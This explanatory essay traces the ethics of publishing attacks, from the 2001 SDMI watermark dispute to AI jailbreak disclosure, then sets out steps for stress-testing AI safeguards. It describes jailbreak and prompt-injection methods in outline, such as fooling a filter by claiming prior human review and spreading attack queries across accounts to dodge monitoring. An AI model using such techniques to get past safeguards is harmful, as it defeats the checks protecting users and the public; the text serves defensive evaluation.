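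Failed attempts reveal attackers. On the most resistant model in the 2025 agent contest, attackers failed about 67 times for each success, whereas an honest user rarely sets off a good filter. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless requests, and a customer sends 200 requests in a month. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of five or more that month is about one in 13 million. A developer could therefore investigate every customer with five or more alarms in a month and rarely investigate an innocent one.

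In practice, false alarms cluster among certain users. A chemist or security engineer may trigger the same filter every day for good reasons, so a simple count of alarms would single out the people with the best reasons for triggering it. Anthropic partly addresses this by vetting some users and exempting them from the filters. For everyone else, it later runs more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreak attempts that the real-time filters may have missed.

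UK AISI's own attack ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The institute thought an ordinary account would probably have lost access after triggering so many alarms. Before publishing, it shared the results with Anthropic and OpenAI, and both developed specific countermeasures.

An attacker can try to hide the pattern by spreading queries over many accounts, much as Westfeld used more than one internet address in BOWS. Monitoring also does little against someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person, because a method that works on the first try produces no failed attempts to detect. Monitoring is most useful for slowing the search for new attacks, and it works best when the developer can find and fix a weakness before the method spreads.

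## Who should be allowed to publish a working attack?

What people publish about a weakness they find affects whether the developer can fix it before an attack spreads. In 2001, the SDMI researchers asked a US court to rule that they could publish, but the judge dismissed the case without deciding. For AI, companies' own terms largely determine what researchers may publish. The arguments for and against publishing are old, but their strength depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness, which other systems share it, and how much harm an unskilled person could do with the details.

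### From the prize to the threat

The Princeton-led team had turned down SDMI's prize because they would have had to promise to stay silent. In a draft of their paper, Felten (2001) and his co-authors noted that the money was worth a few days of a skilled security consultant's time and would probably have been shared with many other winners. Wallach (2001), one of the team's Rice members, said in a court declaration that the Rice group finished its experiments before the deadline, leaving only the writing for later, because SDMI's permission to attack the files ended with the contest.

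The team submitted its paper to the Information Hiding Workshop, a research conference scheduled for April 2001 in Pittsburgh. The reviewers ranked it highly and accepted it in February. On 31 March, Felten sent a copy to Joseph Winograd, the chief technology officer of Verance, whose watermark the team believed was technology A. Winograd replied that the paper gave needless detail, such as exact frequencies, and that this detail would mainly help people remove the marks. EFF's complaint quotes him as suggesting that the two sides could find a version that suited both.

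Three days later, on 9 April, Matthew Oppenheim, SDMI's secretary and a senior RIAA executive, took a much harder line in a letter to Felten, reprinted in *A Copy of the Letter Professor Felten Received from the RIAA* (Oppenheim, 2001). He argued that the click-through agreement let entrants attack the sample files but did not expressly let them tell others what they had learned. He said that publishing would therefore break the agreement, and that the researchers might face a lawsuit under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). He asked the team to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed. He sent copies of the letter to Princeton's general counsel, Felten's head of department, the workshop's programme chair and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the chair worked.

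The argument that the agreement barred publication was weak, because SDMI had demanded silence only from winners who took the money. If all entrants already had to keep quiet, SDMI would not have needed to pay for silence. The threat under the DMCA was harder to dismiss, because SDMI had expressly reserved its rights under that law.

In the talks that followed, Winograd sent 25 requests for changes on 17 April, including the removal of whole diagrams and sections. According to EFF's complaint, more than half of the requests concerned technologies that apparently belonged to other companies, and the researchers thought no respectable conference would have accepted the paper with those changes.

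The workshop's organisers disagreed among themselves. On 19 April the programme chair announced that the paper could go ahead only if everyone with an interest in it, including SDMI and the RIAA, certified that they had no objection. McHugh, the workshop's general chair, recalls in *Declaration of John McHugh* (2001) that this in effect gave the industry a veto. On 24 April he and the programme committee overruled the decision and invited the team to speak as planned.

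By then the paper was already public. According to a message on the Interesting People mailing list (2001), someone posted the letter and a draft of the paper on Cryptome, a website for leaked documents, on 20 April. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* says that nobody knew who had leaked them.

The researchers withdrew anyway. On 26 April, Felten told the workshop that lawsuits are costly and uncertain whatever their merits, and that the team did not want to expose its employers and the organisers to one. The same day, Oppenheim said in a statement that SDMI had never intended to sue and had written the letter out of a sense of obligation to the companies that had submitted their inventions for testing.

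McHugh recalls that a second paper on the SDMI contest went ahead at the same workshop without objections. This was presumably *An Analysis of One of the SDMI Candidates* (Boeuf and Stern, 2001), which appears in the workshop's proceedings. If Boeuf and Stern had analysed a mark that was not yet on sale, that could explain the different treatment, but not why Verance had asked the Princeton-led team to cut material about its competitors' marks.

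### What the DMCA forbids

Section 1201 of the DMCA bans getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans making or distributing technology designed mainly for that purpose. A researcher who publishes an attack has to worry about the second ban too, if a court might treat the publication as such technology.

A paper and a program can contain the same attack. Craver and colleagues described their attack on technology F with a formula, and they also wrote a short program called "Tiny Warp" that carried it out. Their lawyer told the court that the law clearly covered publishing the program. He also said that Verance's outside lawyer had called even the paper a recipe for circumvention. But the US government argued that the law did not apply to the researchers' academic work.

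The DMCA has narrow exceptions for research. The one for encryption research requires that the researcher obtained the copy lawfully, needed to break the protection to do the research, and made a good-faith effort to get permission first. A court deciding whether it applies also considers whether the researcher published in a way meant to advance knowledge or in a way that helps people infringe copyright. The statute defines encryption as scrambling and unscrambling information with mathematical formulas. A watermark leaves the music unscrambled, so this exception probably would not cover an attack on one. Another exception covers security testing of a computer or network, but only with the permission of its owner or operator.

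### A lawsuit that settled little

On 6 June 2001, eight of the nine researchers sued the RIAA, SDMI, Verance and the US attorney general. They asked the court to rule that they could lawfully publish, and that the DMCA violated the constitutional right to free speech if it stopped them. USENIX, a computing association that had accepted the paper for its August conference, joined the suit. It had an extra reason for concern because it earned money from its conferences, and the DMCA's criminal penalties apply to violations committed for financial gain.

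The RIAA conceded that the April letter had been "far too strong and threatening" and said that Felten should publish. The two sides drafted an agreement in which the defendants would promise not to sue over three papers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001), the defendants refused to sign it because the researchers would not also drop the case. The team presented its paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August, and nobody sued.

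Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the case on 28 November. He explained that federal courts can decide only real disputes, and that the researchers feared a lawsuit the other side had repeatedly promised not to bring. He compared them to "Don Quixotes feeling threatened by windmills". He also said he could not rule on papers that nobody had written yet, and he mentioned the DMCA's research exceptions without deciding whether any of them applied.

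The researchers chose not to appeal. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) cites the government's statement in court that the DMCA does not apply to "scientists attempting to study access control technologies". EFF's legal director, Cindy Cohn, thought the statement was broad enough to cover all researchers (*More on the decision not to appeal the Felten case*, message forwarded by Schoen, 2002). But it was only the government's position in one case, and it would not stop a copyright owner from suing somebody else.

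Another researcher, Benjamin Edelman, wanted to examine the list of websites blocked by a filtering program and to share his results and tools. In April 2003, a court dismissed his request for a ruling because he had not yet completed the research that might break the law, according to the ACLU, which represented him. Felten's team had no dispute over the three papers it had already published safely, and Edelman had not done enough research to have one. A researcher who wants a court ruling may therefore have to take the legal risk first.

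That risk had already affected other work. Min Wu, one of the SDMI researchers, removed a chapter on the contest from the online version of her doctoral thesis. EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* summarizes a declaration by Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who had found severe flaws in HDCP, a system for protecting digital video on its way to a screen. He kept the details to himself because he sometimes travelled to the United States. These accounts show that a threat against one team could deter people from publishing even if they had never received a letter. They do not show how common such decisions were, because they come from people supporting the lawsuit and most were written before the government gave its assurance.

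### The case for secrecy

Verance's watermark was already in use on DVD-Audio discs and in products that followed SDMI's Phase I specification. A company can't change the watermark on a disc it has already sold, so an attack that works on that disc will keep working. As the record companies had argued, lawsuits also couldn't undo the damage once copies had spread.

Winograd's request for less detail deserves to be taken seriously on its own. Other researchers can learn that an echo-based watermark is vulnerable without knowing every delay. Few music fans could have worked out the delays themselves, but many could have run someone else's program that used them. Publishing the idea without the delays might therefore have kept much of the scientific value and helped fewer copiers.

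Outsiders can't check a result without some of the details. Craver and colleagues' measurements let readers judge SDMI's claim that at least three technologies had survived. If they had reported only that they removed all four, readers would have had just two conflicting claims. Verance was a poor judge of which details to cut because it had a commercial interest in the answer.

### The case for publication

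Keeping an attack secret works only if the people who would misuse it can't find it themselves. With music, a single skilled pirate can remove the mark from a song and put the clean copy online, where everyone else can download it without knowing anything about watermarks. Other entrants had also found working attacks, so keeping the Princeton-led team's paper out of a workshop would not have made that knowledge disappear.

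Buyers also need to know about failures, which sellers have little reason to disclose. A record company deciding whether to pay for a watermark, or an electronics company deciding whether to build a detector into every player, would want to know that academics had removed the mark in three weeks.

McHugh added that, in the history of cryptography, good ciphers have come from repeated rounds in which one group publishes a design, another breaks it, and somebody builds a better one, and rarely from companies working in private. The designers of the BOWS-2 watermark later improved it in this way. McHugh also reported that the workshop's planners generally felt the United States might no longer be a suitable place to hold it.

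A simple model helps in comparing the two cases. Suppose people exploit a weakness at a rate of *a* times a month while few know about it, and *b* times a month after publication. The developer would take *T* months to fix it if it stayed quiet, and *t* months if it became public. Publication then reduces the total abuse if

b × t < a × T.

If publication triples the rate of abuse but cuts the time to a fix from twelve months to three, total abuse falls by a quarter. If no fix is possible, *t* and *T* are both the remaining life of the product, and publication can only increase the abuse of copies already sold. Any benefit then has to come from effects outside the formula, as buyers avoid the flawed product and designers don't repeat the mistake. This benefit was large for SDMI, because the Phase II marks were still candidates, and smaller for Verance's discs, although labels could still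 stop making them.

### The Copyright Office and AI research

AI researchers have asked for clearer protection from the same law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exceptions to the DMCA's ban on circumvention, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exception for research on biases in generative AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

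The head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exception. She accepted that the trustworthiness of AI matters, but concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own online platforms, not from section 1201. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, had supported an exception. The Librarian followed Perlmutter's advice in full, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records.

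Her reasoning makes practical sense, because an exception to copyright law will not reopen a researcher's account if a company closes it over suspicious prompts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the decision as partly good news for this reason, but warns that researchers still lack a clear safe harbour, a promise that they will not face legal action for good-faith work. In its view, breaking encryption to study an AI system for something other than security is probably still illegal, and some research could also fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

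A successful petition could have given a researcher the right to carry out an attack but still left it uncertain whether they could release the code. These temporary exceptions cover the act of circumvention, not the distribution of tools for it.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round on 9 June 2026 and issued a notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. The current exceptions run until 2027, so the 2024 position stands for now.

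### Bounties, accounts and safe harbours

For most people who attack AI models, the terms they accept from a company matter more than the DMCA. In 2025, OpenAI ran a bounty related to biological weapons that offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Accepted entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company.

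SDMI's terms were looser in that entrants could do the work first and then choose between the prize and the right to publish. An entrant who signs an agreement like OpenAI's before starting can't regain that right by turning down the money. These stricter terms are easier to defend when the answers might help somebody make a weapon, but they also let the company decide whether the public hears that its safeguard failed.

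A researcher can avoid these terms by working outside a bounty, but then risks losing access. UK AISI ran its automated attack from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. A university researcher without that exemption might not have been able to finish the same experiment.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow the rules for reporting what they find. Companies would also promise to protect those people's accounts from suspension. To identify genuine researchers, a company could let an independent body, such as a university, vouch for them, and it could offer a fair appeal to anyone it suspends.

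The main objection is that a criminal's prompts can look exactly like a researcher's. A company that exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research would lose one of its best defences, since repeated failed attempts often reveal an attacker. Checking people in advance avoids this problem. But a company that does the checking itself can choose its own critics, so an outside body is an important part of the proposal. The promise would bind only the companies that make it, so a prosecutor or a third party could still take action.

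*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends standard flaw reports, so that companies can reproduce problems quickly, and disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. It also calls for a shared system to pass each report to everyone affected.

This would extend what software engineers call coordinated disclosure to AI. A researcher tells the developer privately, gives it a limited time to fix the weakness, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline matters as much as the private warning, because without a deadline a developer can delay publication indefinitely by saying it is still working on a fix.

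### The quarrel over Glaze

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix will reach the people at risk. A fix often can't reach the people who rely on Glaze, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023. An artist runs a picture through Glaze before posting it online. The program makes small changes that people barely notice but that should mislead an AI model trained on the picture about the artist's style.

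*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and similar tools. It found that simple methods, such as enlarging a picture with ordinary AI software before training on it, greatly weakened the protection, and concluded that the tools gave artists a false sense of security. The Glaze team responded with an updated version.

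Critics of publication reasonably complained that the paper showed imitators how to get around Glaze, which individual artists with few other defences relied on. Even an imperfect tool can discourage someone who won't make an effort. The developers had also never promised permanent protection, and they warn users that future techniques might overcome Glaze and expose art it once protected.

Delaying publication would have done little to protect pictures already online. An artist can post a new version of a picture, but can't change the copies that other people have downloaded. With each month of delay, more artists would have posted work that they might otherwise have kept back. And because the attack used common software, an imitator might have found it by accident while trying to improve the quality of the training pictures. In this case, the argument for telling users promptly is stronger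 than the argument for waiting, though publishing ready-made code is harder to justify than publishing the result.

The two disputes have the same structure. In 2001 it was easy to side with academics against the record industry, but many people would probably now rather side with artists against AI researchers. These sympathies don't affect whether the protection works or whether the people relying on it should know if it doesn't.

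### Patches, shared weaknesses and weapons

A company that runs its model on its own servers can change a filter for every user at once. In the model above, this makes *t* very short, so a brief delay before publication does little harm and can prevent most of the extra abuse. UK AISI followed this approach when it warned Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing its attack. The Verance watermark could not be changed for every user at once.

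A quick patch does not always remove the weakness, though. A filter trained on one jailbreak may miss a reworded version, so a researcher who publishes after the first patch could give attackers a good starting point. It makes sense to attack the patched system again before publishing. Developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, have less control because people can keep using the old copy, which puts these developers much closer to the position of a company that has already sold a million discs.

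Private disclosure becomes harder when an attack works on several companies' models. If a researcher tells only one company and then publishes once it has a fix, users of the other models are exposed. Telling every company solves that problem but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the report, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

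The slowest company also determines how long everyone has to wait. A fixed deadline limits that delay. A shared reporting system could send the full attack only to companies whose models it works on, and send the others instructions on how to test for it.

The argument that attackers will find a flaw anyway is weaker for weapons than for music. One expert can remove a music watermark and give everybody the result, so hiding the method from amateurs achieves little. Chatbot filters for biological weapons are mainly there to stop amateurs. A state laboratory may not need a chatbot's help, but an untrained person might be able to copy a universal jailbreak from a paper even if they couldn't find one themselves. Keeping the working prompt secret could therefore prevent harm, even if a few experts already know it.

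The scale of the harm matters too. A record company can lose some sales to piracy and stay in business, so it makes sense to weigh extra copying now against better watermarks later. A single successful attack with a weapon could kill many people, and no later improvement would make up for that. Publication would have to bring a very large benefit to justify even a small increase in that risk.

This is a reason to withhold the prompt and the dangerous answers, but not the fact that a safeguard failed. A researcher can report how many forbidden questions the model answered, how long the attack took and the general kind of weakness it used. An independent body such as UK AISI can check the full evidence in private and confirm the result. Winograd's proposal to publish without the exact numbers is therefore more persuasive for a weapons filter than for a music watermark, provided the company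 selling the filter does not decide which numbers to remove.

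## How should an AI safeguard be stress-tested?

Unlike a record company with songs already sold, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can repair a broken safeguard, limit what its users do and search its logs for attacks. Its testers should therefore measure how long the safeguard takes to break, how many alarms the attacker sets off and how quickly the company can respond.

Developers can respond quickly to what testers find. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two conventional software flaws and at first thought an attacker could not use them. It then combined them with a prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have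 let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Attackers can retrain copies of an openly released model until the copies stop refusing requests, and the developer can't patch those copies. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker could change only the picture given to an image classifier, but can change both the input and the model when the model is open. The tester has to search a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions as the picture alone. Jailbreak prompts are therefore a poor test of an open model's safeguards.

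### Harm has no formula

A watermark detector gives a yes-or-no result, and PSNR measures the damage to the picture. Nobody has a comparable formula for harmful text. Rando and colleagues recount that researchers first searched a model's replies for certain phrases, and later used a second language model to judge whether a reply was harmful. Researchers studying image classifiers could also limit the attacker, for instance to changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, but there is no natural limit on what a person may type to a chatbot. It isn't even obvious which attacks should count, since a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage gets back only text they already had.

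Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many defences for image classifiers, warned alignment researchers in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that researchers still got the testing of image defences wrong even though it is nearly mechanical. His example was a defence from a leading security conference. The defence's own test attack had made the classifier more accurate instead of less. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

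According to Carlini, the field had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very little progress. He could check a new image defence in two days, but he thought nobody knew how to do the same for a language model. He thought text might be easier to defend than images because it has fewer possible inputs, but he expected it to be harder to tell whether a text defence had worked.

His warning applies most directly to a defence that has to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. People attacking a hosted chatbot have less access, and the company can monitor them. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that several imperfect safeguards together may be secure enough in practice. Testers can't prove that a chatbot will never produce harmful text, but they can estimate the resources a particular kind of attacker would need to make it do so.

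### Step 1: State the claim and describe the attacker

The developer first has to say what the safeguard should prevent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends turning a usage policy into a requirement. For example, "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". It also recommends naming the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them.

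*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers an imaginary company whose attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A description this specific makes the company's safety claim testable, whereas "our model is secure" could refer to any attacker from a teenager to a state laboratory.

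The claim also has to name the kind of misuse it covers. FAR.AI's talk *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests, but about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Companies had put most of their effort into the biological requests. A developer could truthfully advertise the five-hour figure and still mislead customers about how well the model resists other kinds of misuse.

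An attacker's knowledge and access matter as much as skill. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see inside the model, attackers who see its replies and the probabilities it assigned to possible words, and attackers who see only its replies. Testers who claim a safeguard is robust should state which of these attackers the claim covers and how many hours, queries or dollars the attacker can use.

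### Step 2: Give the testers at least as much as the attacker

Testers have weeks to break a safeguard, while the public can keep trying for as long as the model stays online. Giving testers extra information can make up for some of this difference. Clymer and colleagues propose giving testers details of the safeguards and letting them search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a criminal might. The company would pay testers large sums for succeeding, and the testers would own no shares in the company.

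In 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers much more access than ordinary users get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what its testers received: early versions of the filters, details of their design and known weaknesses, and the filters' live scores. Testers also received unprotected versions of the model, so they could develop an attack without defences in place and then adapt it to each one added. This access gave them far more information than SDMI's oracle gave its challengers. The testers found, among other things, that they could bypass an early filter entirely by falsely telling it that a human had already reviewed the material.

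A test like this can make a safeguard look weaker than it is in practice. OpenAI turned off account bans for UK AISI and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI noted that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for real attackers to discover.

Clymer and colleagues deal with this by testing bans separately. In the main test, nobody loses an account, but the organisers add time to a tester's score whenever the company would have issued a ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the company's identity checks and open a new account. If that takes two days, a tester who would have lost four accounts has eight days added to their score. This keeps the main test efficient while still counting the protection that bans provide.

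The testers should also attack the finished product. UK AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters, which a test of the filters alone would have missed.

### Step 3: Let people and programs adapt

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) shows how much more often attacks succeed when testers adapt them to the model. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on the AgentDojo benchmark. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on the rest. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which the testers had not used to develop them.

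Setting tasks aside was important because the 81% success rate might otherwise have partly reflected tricks that worked only on the tasks the testers had practised on.

People and programs find different weaknesses, so a good test uses both. Nasr and colleagues found that people still succeeded where their search program failed, but large contests are expensive and the entrants vary in skill. Once a person has an idea, a program can refine it. Anthropic reports that government testers built a system that improved a fairly weak jailbreak step by step until it was universal.

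Nasr and colleagues also advise researchers who design a defence to spend time attacking it by hand, because they know best where it might be weak. But the designers also most want it to work, so outsiders need to attack it too.

Testers can save effort by starting with attacks that beat the most resistant models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a Gray Swan contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models and broke every model at least once. As in Gray Swan's earlier agent contest, attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones. The reverse did not hold, so a collection of attacks that beat less resistant models is an easy test of a safeguard.

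### Step 4: Check the judge

Errors by the judge, the program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is. Rando and colleagues describe judges that count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. They also warn that an attack can fool both the filter and the judge, so that a successful attack is recorded as a failure. In the extreme case, a developer builds the judge into the safeguard and blocks every output the judge would count as a successful attack, which guarantees the safeguard a perfect score.

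Even a small error rate in the judge matters a great deal when successes are rare. Suppose five of 10,000 attempts succeed, and the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes. It will report about 100 false successes. People should therefore check every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures.

The people grading the replies need to know the subject. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Clymer and colleagues propose scoring each reply against the unprotected model's, much as Anthropic's bounty did. This avoids crediting the attacker for a reply that the model has filled with errors, but only if the grader can spot them.

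### Step 5: Measure the harm to ordinary use

A model that refuses every request is safe but useless. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that companies publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests, as well as how well they stop harmful ones.

If attacks are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless requests. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Almost any filter would do well on requests for recipes and holiday plans, so the test should use harmless requests that the filter is likely to confuse with attacks, such as questions from biology students and security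 engineers.

GovAI's report also suggests placing fewer restrictions on vetted scientists and using other oversight to compensate. Each arrangement needs its own test, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers.

### Step 6: Retest after every fix

A patched filter may still miss a reworded attack, so the patch needs its own test. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised a harmful conversation in code, Anthropic redesigned its filters to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking that one example. Repeated rounds of work between OpenAI and UK AISI from May to August 2025 produced more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, according to OpenAI, finding a universal attack on its biological safeguards took sophisticated techniques and triggered so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

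That progress did not guarantee that safeguards would hold for later models or other kinds of misuse. The Decoder reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. A customer would therefore know that the old version failed and that OpenAI had tried to fix it, but not whether the fix worked.

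According to the security company Penligent's summary of what OpenAI published about the next model, GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI blocked the ones it had received, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Repeated breaks like these are evidence about attacks nobody has found yet, because if testers find a new jailbreak within hours in every round, they will probably find another in the next.

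Companies also change hosted models without announcing it, which makes old results hard to reproduce, as Rando and colleagues complain. A test report should therefore give the exact model version and the date of the test.

### Step 7: Report the failures and the effort

UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that UK AISI found in 2025 that safeguards had improved, but every system it tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. If every system can be bypassed, a buyer learns very little from a pass or fail result. It is more useful to know how much work the bypass took, which attacks the testers tried, and what each successful attack would let an attacker do.

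An average success rate can hide the most serious weakness. CAISI measured how often attacks succeeded at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them. The average was 57%. A company that looked only at that figure would miss its most urgent problem, which was that attacks often succeeded in downloading and running a malicious program. This could open the way to many other attacks.

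Clymer and colleagues propose a graph for each tester, with the time spent on one axis and the number of forbidden requests answered on the other. The developer can then estimate how much the safeguards slow down a harmful project:

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many the attacker would make each day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. The chance of having succeeded by a given time is p₀ without safeguards and p₁ with them. The equation means that the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer to do so.

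Suppose a project needs 60 answers and the attacker can use three a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days. If each answer takes an extra half day of jailbreaking, the project takes 50 days, and some people will give up. The developer combines this delay with experts' estimates of how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage a successful attempt would do.

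When an attacker has to spend the effort matters as well as the total. An attacker who spends half a day on every answer has to keep working throughout the project, but one who spends 30 days finding a universal jailbreak can get every later answer with almost no effort, and so can anyone who receives a copy.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing after release. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the company's limit, so a company that could respond within one month would have had time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It also suits only harmful projects that take a long time, because if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, the damage could come before the company notices.

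### What a thousand clean attempts are worth

Many test reports include a line such as "no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts". If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the highest rate that still fits this result at the usual 95% confidence level is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%.

Statisticians use the shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of clean attempts. A rate of 0.3% sounds low, but an attacker who also makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate succeeds with probability

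1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Rearranging the first equation shows that no test, however large, can rule out near-certain success for an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

The 95% is a worst case, not a forecast. Someone who initially considered every value of p equally likely and then saw 1,000 attempts fail would put the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 at about 50%, which is still high.

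Real attempts are not independent, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed, so an estimate that assumes independence can be too high or too low. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose only from 57% to 80%.

An adaptive attacker uses each failure to decide what to try next, so the chance of success can rise with each attempt. Suppose it is 0.001% on the first attempt, 0.002% on the second, and so on up to 1% on the thousandth. A test that stops after 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of finding no successful attack, while an attacker who continues to 1,000 has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. After one attack works, later attempts may be nearly certain to work too.

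The testers' attempts may also be less varied than their number suggests. A thousand rewordings of ten tricks are closer to ten tests than to a thousand. With ten tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26%, not 0.3%. Even that limit assumes the attacker will choose from the same pool of tricks as the testers, but a good attacker looks for one they missed. Testers should report how many different approaches they tried and whether they were still making progress when they stopped.

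### How official guidance compares

The AI Security Institute's *Principles* sets out five stages in which the developer states the requirements, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments and decides whether all this is enough. The institute also recommends that outsiders collect or review the evidence. This matches most of the procedure above, but the institute lists static tests as one acceptable kind of evidence alongside attacks by people and programs, so a developer could give static tests too much weight. CAISI is firmer and advises that evaluations need to be adaptive.

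Neither document sets a pass mark. GovAI's report concludes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether a safeguard is effective or to compare it with another company's. In January 2026, CAISI was still asking the public for advice on measuring the security of AI agents (Federal Register, 2026). FAR.AI has tried to fill the gap with a minimum standard, launched with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The standard consists entirely of defences that some companies already use, so it would be hard for a company to argue that it is impractical, though common defences can still be weak.

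The companies' own reports mix fixed and adaptive tests. In its account of developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the newer model is better at refusing this kind of attack, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against someone who had studied it. The result also leaves out the separate filters that OpenAI adds around the model.

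### Fixed tests and the cost of adaptive ones

Fixed tests are still worth running. Software engineers call them regression tests, because they show whether a change has brought back an old fault. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes checking the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then running new automated attacks. Rerunning old jailbreaks costs little and shows whether any of them work again, but not whether new ones would. A clean result means even less if the developer trained the filter on the same jailbreaks, so it makes sense to keep some of them out of training.

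The main objection to full adaptive testing is the time and computing it takes. OpenAI put more than 5,000 hours into three rounds of testing its biological safeguards, which is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Automated attacks can also require a lot of computing. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient attack uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a single short string of text. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary company that updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and no company could repeat thousands of hours of human testing every day.

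A developer can run the fixed list after every update, automated attacks before every major release, and a standing bounty for as long as the model is available. It can run the cheap tests first. The developers of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply did not need 5,000 hours of expert work to learn that their safeguards were weak. Expensive testing is for safeguards that pass the cheap tests, and for misuse serious enough that the harm from a missed weakness would far outweigh the cost of the test.
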